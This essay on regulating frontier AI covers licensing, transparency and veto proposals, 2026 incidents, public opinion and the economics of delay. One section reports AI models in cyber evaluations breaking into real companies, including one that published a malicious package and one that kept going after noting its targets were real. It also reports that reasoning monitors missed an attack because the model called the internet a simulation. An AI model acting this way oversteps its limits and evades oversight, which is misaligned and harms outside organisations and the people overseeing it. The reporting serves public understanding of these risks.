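# Regulating frontier AI: how to limit public harm while research and economic growth continue

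## What does it mean to regulate frontier AI without stopping it?

Frontier AI regulation is the body of laws, official powers and enforceable duties that governs the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. Much other AI law deals with particular settings, such as policing or critical infrastructure, but the same frontier model can write software, explain a blood test and look for weaknesses in a computer network. A government trying to prevent the worst uses therefore has to regulate a product that people want for its other uses. Regulating such a model without stopping it means keeping dangerous versions and uses away from the public while developers continue to train, study and sell the rest. People disagree about how much a developer should have to prove, to whom, and how early.

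### Frontier models and the five points of control

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train a foundation model on a broad range of data, and others can then adapt it to many tasks. The word "could" matters because a rule has to apply to a model before anyone knows whether it is dangerous. The paper concedes that this definition is too loose for a statute, so lawmakers identify frontier models by the developer's revenue, the results of capability tests, or training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposes in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) to cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year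 from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It adds that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, which would make a fixed threshold out of date.

A model usually goes through training, internal deployment, limited release, general release and later updates. A rule can apply at any of these stages.

Training is the long computation that produces a model. A government can require a permit before training starts, or require the developer to protect the model from theft, which can happen well before release. US law already controls some dangerous development this way. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

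Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model, for instance to write code or run research, before or without any public release. Rules on release don't cover this use, even though a model can have large effects from inside a company. Anderljung and colleagues point out that some models may never be sold. Anthropic would require developers to disclose, in their six-monthly risk reports, any internal model substantially riskier than the ones they offer to customers.

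In a limited release, only selected customers get access to a model. A rule can set who they are and which safeguards apply. Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model for harm, such as a filter on dangerous requests. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models in mid-2026, reportedly at the US government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Staged deployment repeats this step with successively larger or less trusted groups, with a new decision before each.

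General release makes the model available to everyone. At this stage, a government can impose approval regulation, under which a product may not be released until a public authority has judged evidence about its safety. It can also grant conditional approval, which lapses if the developer fails to meet continuing duties or limits.

Later updates need their own rules because a model's abilities change over time. Developers retrain it and connect it to new tools, and users find better ways of prompting it, such as asking it to reason step by step. A one-time approval would cover none of these changes. Regulators have less control over updates to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In February 2023 Meta shared the parameters of its LLaMA model with researchers who had applied for them. Within a week users had posted them on several websites, and no later order could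 have recalled them.

People disagree about when the main control should apply. Chatham House, a London policy institute, objects that strict controls immediately before release do not slow development at the frontier. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal to certify models much as US authorities certify aircraft, reaches a similar conclusion and places controls at every stage from early development to use after release. However, earlier controls affect more ordinary research, including the safety research that regulators want more of.

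### Acting before harm and after it

Duties to disclose, test and obtain approval apply before harm, while corrective orders, recalls and liability for damages mostly follow it. Rules that apply after harm don't require anyone to predict it, and a developer whose model does no damage pays little. They also have some effect in advance, since a company that expects to pay for damage has reason to look for it. But somebody usually has to be hurt first, and recalling a product takes time. In 1937, as *Certified Safe* recounts, an American drug company checked a new liquid medicine for flavor, appearance and fragrance, then shipped it around the country. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze. More than 100 people had died by the time federal officials retrieved the last of it, which took nearly all of the Food and Drug Administration's inspectors and chemists. The next year, Congress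 began to require evidence of safety before sale.

Those deaths were visible harm, which is damage that has already happened and that people can see and trace to its source. In AI, fake pornographic images of real people are an example. Latent risk is harm that a model could cause but hasn't yet, and that people know of only from tests or argument. For example, an evaluation (a test of a model's abilities, behavior or safeguards) might show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, though no one has used it that way. Neither term describes severity, and a latent risk may be far more serious than a visible harm.

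A government that waits for visible harm before regulating AI can act on firm evidence but may act too late, while one that acts earlier has to rely on tests and forecasts. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that good policy has to address some risks before they cause visible harm, using modeling, simulation and adversarial testing as well as observed harms. They also acknowledged that AI evaluation is not yet a rigorous science and that experts disagree about how likely the severe harms are.

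### The two errors

Any pre-release check, whether a company or a government runs it, can fail by approving a dangerous model or by holding back a safe one.

An invented example shows why it is hard to reduce both the number of safe models blocked and the number of dangerous models released. Suppose a regulator reviews 90 safe models and 6 dangerous ones, using a test that gives each a risk score. The safe models' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 60, and the dangerous models' scores from 40 to 100. If the regulator blocks everything above 60, all the safe models are released, but so are 2 dangerous ones. If it blocks everything above 40, no dangerous model is released, but 30 safe ones are blocked. Between 40 and 60, lowering the threshold blocks more dangerous models but also more safe ones. If a better test gave the dangerous models scores from 50 to 100, the regulator could stop all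 of them with a threshold of 50 and block 15 safe models instead of 30.

Real regulators are worse off than this one. They do not know how many of the models before them are dangerous, the developer usually knows more than they do, and a model may behave differently under test than in use. Releasing a dangerous model can also produce victims and headlines, whereas holding back a safe one can delay a discovery or prevent a business from opening, and hardly anyone counts those losses. Officials who fear blame therefore have a reason to hold back too much, while fear of losing a race gives companies a reason to release too much.

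Anderljung and colleagues expected that the right choice would often lie between full release and no release, with the model available under safeguards matched to its assessed risk.

### From a licensing proposal to a veto

The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" contained most of the options that governments are now weighing. Its 24 contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper gave three reasons for treating frontier models differently from other software: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, users find ways around safeguards, and abilities spread quickly through theft, imitation and open release. It proposed a process for writing safety standards, duties to register and report so that regulators could see what developers were building, and some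 means of enforcement. The enforcement options ranged from voluntary certification, through fines from a supervisory authority, to a government license for wide release and possibly for development.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) argues that voluntary certification would probably not be enough. But it does not call for licensing straight away, because it says licensing makes sense only for the highest-risk activities and warns that premature rules could become hard to change, burden safety research and strengthen incumbents.

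California's legislature tried a middle course in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million in damage. From 2026 they would also have needed a yearly outside audit. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that they would have had to be able to switch off models under their control and to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. They would not have needed the state's permission to release a model. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi read the bill as mostly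 requiring developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected, in effect, that the bill regulated both too little and too much. Because it selected models by cost and compute, he argued, smaller specialized models could be just as dangerous yet escape it, and the public might gain a "false sense of security." He also argued that it would hold large systems to strict standards even when they performed the most basic functions. The first objection has some force, and Anderljung and colleagues had also wanted the scope of regulation to depend on more than compute. But judging each system by its actual risk, as Newsom proposed, depends on tests that were immature in 2024, and a size threshold at least spares small developers. Bommasani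 and colleagues, whose report Newsom requested in the month of the veto, later described thresholds as often imperfect but necessary. Despite the veto, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public.

### Four positions in 2026

The argument now runs between four broad positions, and some participants hold more than one of them.

Supporters of self-regulation and existing law see government interference as a threat to economic growth and the American lead over China. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports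 (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). They are to hire the auditors by December 31 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The best argument for this approach is that developers know their models best and do sometimes hold back. OpenAI, for example, halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. But Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, said he was skeptical of "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to recent hacking incidents.

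Under compulsory transparency, developers still decide whether to release a model, but they no longer control what others know about it. Bommasani and colleagues call the principle "trust but verify." Companies would publish information about their models and safety practices, the law would protect whistleblowers and outside testers, and a reporting system would collect reports of harm after release. Supporters weigh the public's lack of information against a modest burden on industry. A disclosure rule is a low-risk first step because it cannot hold back a safe model and the evidence it yields can improve later rules. California has since adopted a law of this kind. However, disclosure by itself cannot stop the release of a dangerous model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made that complaint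 in June 2026 and called existing transparency legislation insufficient.

Anthropic, which also signed the voluntary accord, favors testing backed by a government power to block models. The aim is to prevent a catastrophe without giving the government too much discretion. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, an agency could fine developers, bar further releases and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. It could do so only for listed failings, such as a missing independent evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and developers could challenge its decisions in court. Under OpenAI's plan, by contrast, the evaluator cannot block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Senate negotiators have also sought a blocking power, Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington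 block unsafe models* (2026). The federal government can already stop a frontier model from spreading in practice, but Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) found no clear answer to who should make that decision or what evidence should trigger it.

A permit system puts the burden of proof on the developer before the hazard exists. *Certified Safe* proposes that a company get authorization before it trains any model above a compute threshold. During training, the company and the regulator would agree on requirements and on experiments to check each one, and the company could release the model only if it passed. Supporters weigh the next model's benefits against irreversible harms, and they note that few companies can afford such training, so the regulator would have few models to examine. The proposal acknowledges that a company might use an unapproved model internally,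 that reliable experiments for many requirements do not yet exist, and that the threshold may cover safe models. Those who would ban the most advanced development altogether think that no available test could justify a permit, and they accept losing every safe model in that class to avoid a dangerous one.

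## What harm has the public seen, and what remains unseen?

In the AI incidents of 2026, the amount of damage did not correspond to how far AI caused it. The largest loss came from a theft in which AI's role is disputed. The incidents in which models acted with the least human direction did much less damage, and some of the victims never noticed.

### Break-ins during safety tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Prompted by the news, Anthropic searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three real organizations. It later found a fourth incident, from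 January.

All four happened in a common type of hacking exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises. Anthropic's instructions also set no limit on where the model could look. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds for public release, since the purpose was to measure what they could do.

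In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, taking login credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but none of the four runs stopped for that reason. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

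Claude Mythos 5 made the most elaborate effort, which was to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and to get one it tried to obtain money for a phone number. When this failed, it found a free email provider, registered, and published the package. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to access the company's database.

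People made these incidents possible by leaving the connection open and telling the models to attack. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* stressed that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's break-ins would have happened without prompting. Anthropic at first took a similar view, describing its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It revised that account in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model's behavior hardly changed until the proof was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. These rates may not carry over to real systems. The misconfigured network explains how the model reached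 real companies, but the reruns suggest that its persistence had another cause.

Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their models. CNN covered the Meta incident in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express counted three companies hacked by Google's model in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during an AISI test. In that case, the testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

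### A false tip, an emergency patch and a theft

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the tip in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unplanned actions on real websites, and called their impact minimal. The tip was marked as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable," according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The model clearly caused this incident, and the harm was slight partly by luck, since a more plausible tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

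AI played a more helpful part in October's emergency over PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. On October 21, its maintainers released urgent fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before the fixes were in place. Some organizations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The public mostly noticed the precautions.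 The flaws were human mistakes, and attackers might have found them if the auditors had not found them first.

The most costly event was the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. AI played a part in the theft, but how large a part is disputed. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacked tool belonged to Binance and was the only novelty, and that the thieves needed no AI for the other steps. If he is right, a rule on what frontier models may do for attackers would not have addressed the point of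 entry. Rules on how companies secure the AI tools they install would have come closer to addressing it.

### What a test found

On December 1, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps and included no deliberate weak point. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the setup. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research and keeps its corporate, management and research systems separate. A model starts on a machine with access to the network but no account on it. Its only guidance is its objective, which is to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password that would give it control of the Windows systems in the research division.

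*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. In April, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a much easier network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the new network to remain unbeaten for a lot longer.

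The test conditions favored the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the versions that the public uses. The network's machines had automated protection, but no person or AI was watching for attacks or responding to them. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation. A router setup error let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip a stage of the attack that the designers had meant them to complete.

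Other conditions may have held the models back. AISI noted that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. The network also had none of the old, forgotten systems that give attackers openings in many real companies, though it also lacked the cloud security services that many companies rely on. The test therefore does not show how likely the models would be to breach a given company. It does show that, without safeguards, they can get through a well-built network on their own when nobody is actively defending it.

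That is a latent risk, and its size depends on whether the safeguards hold and whether anyone steals the models. OpenAI had reached the same conclusion, rating GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" when it launched the model in mid-November. The rating applies to a model that can, among other things, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI had tested a pre-release version from November 10 to 13, but published its findings about two weeks after the launch.

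Many other latent risks have no test this concrete, and the evidence for them is expert judgment. Semafor reported on an MIT survey of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030. The survey defined a catastrophe as either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, about 16 times the Binance theft. These estimates show how worried specialists are, but they are much weaker evidence than a repeatable test.

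### Why visibility is a poor guide to severity

People know of the break-ins mainly because the developers went looking. The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records but missed the January incident, which came to light only in August, when staff were gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The disclosures in the summer of 2026 therefore partly reflect increased searching after OpenAI's announcement. A regulator that simply counted incidents would reward a developer that never searched, because its public record would look cleaner.

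Monitoring can miss harm too. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the fact, and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack. The model's reasoning described the internet as a simulation, which led the monitors to treat the attack as harmless. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior.

Job losses are also hard to see, because it is difficult to tell which ones AI caused. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Employers have reported milder effects so far. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their headcount, and a year later 14% reported reductions. These figures don't show how many people have lost work to AI. A company may blame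 AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or it may quietly stop hiring beginners, and a graduate who gets no offer has no incident to report. Such losses could affect far more people than a break-in at a few companies, without a single event for the news to cover.

Dramatic events also get a faster political response. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that members of Congress were calling for a government-held "kill-switch" within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. President Trump later suggested further controls. A quick response is useful if the danger is still growing, but it tends to be designed for the last event. A kill switch would not have stopped Anthropic's four incidents, because nobody knew about them while they were happening.

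### What the public wants

Americans were worried about AI well before these incidents. Pew has repeatedly asked them how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. In June 2026, before the break-ins were disclosed in July, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned than excited was also 52% in the summer of 2023.

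Questions about the pace of AI development produce larger majorities. Between September 24 and 28, 2026, the Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked 2,140 adults whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% chose too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Most Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose too fast. The polling firm Verasight found a similar split in September, with 63% for slowing down and 5% for accelerating.

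The wording of a poll question affects how much opposition to AI development people express. In January 2024, Verasight first told people that faster development could improve lives and make economies richer, and that others saw safety risks. *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports that 47% then leaned toward slowing down and 24% toward speeding up. In the summer of 2025, Verasight asked 1,509 adults about a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place." It told them that some experts had proposed the idea but didn't mention any benefits a pause would delay. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% were in favor and 16% against. The two polls also differ in date and subject, but people may well be less keen on a slowdown once they hear about the benefits it could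 delay.

These majorities are not evidence of hostility to the technology. Just Capital, a research organization that studies large companies, found in August 2026 that 78% of Americans who use AI every day supported pausing or slowing development to allow more careful evaluation of each release. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the September poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and about half said so about promoting innovation. These answers support government action in general, but they don't show whether people would prefer a license, an audit or a disclosure law, or how long they would wait for a useful product.

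### Would one serious accident stop innovation?

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, argued in September 2026 that a single serious accident could bring AI innovation to a halt. His argument gives people who care mainly about growth a reason to support modest rules that would prevent such an accident, since a disaster could turn a worried public against the whole industry. A Republican objection blocked his AI safety bill in the Senate, as Belmore reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (2026).

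The usual precedent is nuclear power, where an accident that injured nobody is said to have ended the industry's growth. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread what was happening, and part of a reactor core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that the small release of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health. Even so, the commission held up new operating licenses for about a year and imposed many new requirements. It did not approve construction of another reactor until 2012.

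Reactor orders collapsed before the accident, so the accident cannot have caused the collapse. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and 28 in 1974, but only 13 in the four years from 1975 to 1978, according to figures from the US Energy Information Administration. They later canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and construction costs and interest rates had risen.

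The accident probably did make recovery harder. Plants still under construction in 1979 had to meet the new requirements, which added delay and expense, but interest rates were also climbing toward their peak, so the two effects are hard to separate. France, where the government was committed to nuclear power, kept building reactors through the 1980s. Public fear seems to have done the most lasting damage where the business was already in trouble.

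Other precedents suggest that a halt is less likely. After the poisoned medicine of 1937, Congress required evidence of safety before sale, and the American drug industry still grew enormously. When California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, it let them keep running on city streets, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The summer's break-ins did not stop AI development either. By the end of September they had led to a voluntary accord, while the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). However, none of those break-ins is known to have killed anyone, so they are weak evidence of what would happen after a fatal one.

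Warner's argument is more convincing as a warning about hasty rules than as a prediction that innovation would stop. When the Three Mile Island accident happened, the US government already had a regulator that licensed every nuclear plant and could order specific changes at each one. It would have no comparable licensing system after a serious AI accident, and because most of the public already wants AI development to slow down, Congress might pass much less targeted rules.

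## What does AI add to the economy, and when is a delay worth its cost?

When a rule delays a frontier model by a month, people lose whatever they would have gained from it that month. To decide whether the rule is worth having, a government needs a rough estimate of that gain and of how much harm the delay would prevent. The evidence on the gain improved in 2026, but most of it concerns software and science, and it covers AI tools in general, not the extra benefit of any one release.

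### Measured gains

Spending on AI and productivity gains from AI both raise economic growth, but a delay mainly puts the productivity gains at risk. A new data center adds to national output during construction, even if nobody later finds a good use for its computers. AI raises productivity when it helps people get more done with the same effort. Output per hour of work is the closest official measure of this, though it also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to AI.

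In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour at US businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, with no increase in hours worked, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Single quarters are noisy, and growth over the whole year was 2.4%, slightly more than the bureau had first estimated in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Since late 2019, hourly output has grown by 2.3% a year, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. In manufacturing, hourly output fell slightly over the past year. AI may be contributing to productivity growth, but these figures don't measure how much.

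Studies of particular jobs come closer to isolating the effect of AI. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (packaged versions that other people can install). Their lines of code rose about seventeenfold.

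The gains shrink between writing code and releasing software because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide to publish it. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, so that even unlimited code would produce only a limited increase in finished software. They also found that developers in four app marketplaces had been launching more new apps since mid-2025, but that total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) likewise reports no matching rise in downloads or user reviews.

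This is good evidence that writing code faster does not create value at the same rate. It is weaker evidence about AI's total value in software, because the researchers could judge quality only indirectly and did not cover most of the programs that companies write for their own use. An earlier paper, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), estimated that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that US developers posted, and that this raised code contributions by only 3.6%. The 3.6% describes developers in general, many of whom used AI little, while the 180% applies to people who had adopted the newest tools.

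Scientists report a similar pattern. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 637 scientists with records of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection, according to *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026). Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking what the AI had produced.

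The scientists estimated the hours themselves, and the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Google, which sells AI, led the study and has an interest in large gains, but that gives it little reason to invent a bottleneck.

Because of these bottlenecks, a short delay does less harm. If a laboratory already has more hypotheses than it can test, getting a better hypothesis generator a month late may hardly change what it discovers that year. Its scientists can also keep using the models they have. A delay does more harm where a new model can do the later stages too, or where people can check its work quickly, as they can with a mathematical proof.

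### The break-even test

A check on a model is worth the delay it causes if

p × d × H > B × T

where

- p is the chance that the model would do serious harm without the check;
- d is the share of that harm the check would prevent;
- H is the damage in dollars;
- B is the benefit of the model per month, beyond what existing models already provide;
- T is the delay in months.

The left side is the damage that the check prevents on average, and the right side is the benefit that people lose by waiting.

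As an illustration, suppose the harm would cost $50 billion, the check would prevent half of it, and the model would bring $2 billion a month in benefits. If the chance of serious harm is p, the check prevents p × $25 billion of damage on average. A one-month delay costs $2 billion, so it is worthwhile if p is above 8%. A one-week delay costs about $0.46 billion, so it is worthwhile if p is above about 1.8%.

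The quality of the check matters as much as its speed. If the check would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the break-even chance for a one-month delay rises from 8% to 40%. Only extra waiting counts toward T, because a regulator can test a model while its developer prepares the launch, as AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. B should include protection as well as income, because delaying a better model could leave flaws like those in PHP unfixed for longer.

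A check can also refuse a safe model, which costs far more than a short wait. Let f be the chance that the check refuses a model that is in fact safe, and L the benefit that people lose when this happens. The check is then worthwhile if

p × d × H > B × T + (1 − p) × f × L

The table shows the break-even chance of harm if the check refuses 5% of safe models and the other numbers stay the same.

| What happens to safe models | One-month check | One-week check |
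|---|---|---|
| None refused | 8% | 1.8% |
| 5% refused, each for three months | 9.1% | 3.0% |
| 5% refused, each for a year | 12.2% | 6.3% |

When a check takes one week, wrongful refusals that last a year cost more on average than the delay. A government whose reviews are already quick would therefore gain more from better tests and fast appeals than from shortening reviews by another day or two.

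### What the formula leaves out

Nobody knows p with any precision, and an average hides differences that matter to most people. A 1% chance of losing $5 trillion has the same average cost as a certain loss of $50 billion. A rich country would recover from losing $50 billion, but losing $5 trillion might bring down institutions that it could not rebuild. It isn't clear that any dollar figure makes sense for human extinction.

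The formula can also overstate the cost of a delay, because it counts every delayed benefit as lost. Suppose a model provides $2 billion in benefits a month for a year, until a better one replaces it. If the replacement still arrives on schedule, people lose one month of benefits, or $2 billion. If they instead get the full year of benefits a month late, they lose only the value of having $24 billion sooner, which is about $100 million at 5% annual interest. But some people lose the benefit entirely. A patient who dies before a cure arrives gains nothing from it, which is also the main complaint about delays in drug approval.

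The formula also doesn't show who gains and who loses. The benefits may go to a developer and its customers, while the damage falls on people who never used the model, such as the patients of a hospital that hackers shut down. Workers may also get little of any growth. In the third quarter of 2026, they received 52.7% of US business output as pay and benefits, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. AI may not be the cause, but the figure shows that output can grow quickly while workers' share of it shrinks. A voter could reasonably oppose a delay that passes the test, or support one that fails it, depending on who would bear the losses.

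Economists have built models that address some of these gaps. Four of them lead to quite different recommendations about speed, mostly because their assumptions differ about irreversible harm and how people learn of a danger.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a planner who decides for the whole of society how intensively to use AI, which can be thought of as how many years to use it. More use makes consumption grow faster but also raises the chance of human extinction. According to notes on Jones's talk at the Markus Academy (2023), a Princeton seminar series, the planner maximizes the chance of survival multiplied by people's well-being if they survive.

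The planner should therefore continue as long as another year of AI raises well-being by a larger proportion than it lowers the chance of survival. Suppose, using invented numbers, that well-being starts at 100 and each year of AI carries a 1% risk of extinction. If the first year raises well-being to 103, expected well-being is 0.99 × 103, or about 102, so the year is worth the risk. Further income matters less to people once they are richer, so suppose the second year raises well-being only to 103.5. Expected well-being after two years is then 0.99 × 0.99 × 103.5, or about 101.4, which is lower than after one year, so the planner should stop after the first.

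The result depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. If it loses value quickly, so that a second car matters much less to people than the first, even very fast growth justifies little risk of extinction. Medical progress could justify more risk, because additional years of life may lose value more slowly than additional purchases.

Jones's planner makes a single decision with the risk already known, so the model cannot show whether waiting would help. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension*, published online, adds the option of a pause. A coding error distorted its first table of results, and the corrected version finds that some pause is best under certain assumptions. SIEPR, the Stanford research institute where Jones is a senior fellow, describes his original work as back-of-the-envelope math. Jones's model helps show which assumptions matter, but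 a regulator could not use it to set a release date because nobody has a reliable figure for the risk of extinction.

### Learning by waiting or by using

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can each adopt a new technology that makes productivity grow faster but might turn out to be harmful. Society learns more about the danger over time, but if it adopts the technology everywhere before discovering the harm, it may be unable to switch back. In the model, the best course is therefore to adopt slowly at first and speed up as harm looks less likely.

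Their most surprising result is that faster growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, if the potential damage is large and increases with the technology's productivity. In an invented example, a technology would bring $2 billion in its first year but has a 10% chance of causing $30 billion in permanent damage, and waiting a year would reveal whether it is dangerous. Waiting costs $2 billion and avoids an average of $3 billion in damage, for a net gain of $1 billion. If the technology were twice as powerful, doubling both the benefit and the damage, the net gain from waiting would be $2 billion.

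Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly, because other people bear part of the damage. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that a uniform rule for all sectors helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the economists tentatively favor taxing machine learning and also limiting its use in particular sectors. That combination would suit a technology whose risks differ between sectors such as advertising and power generation, but it is harder to apply to a frontier model, which a company can use in both.

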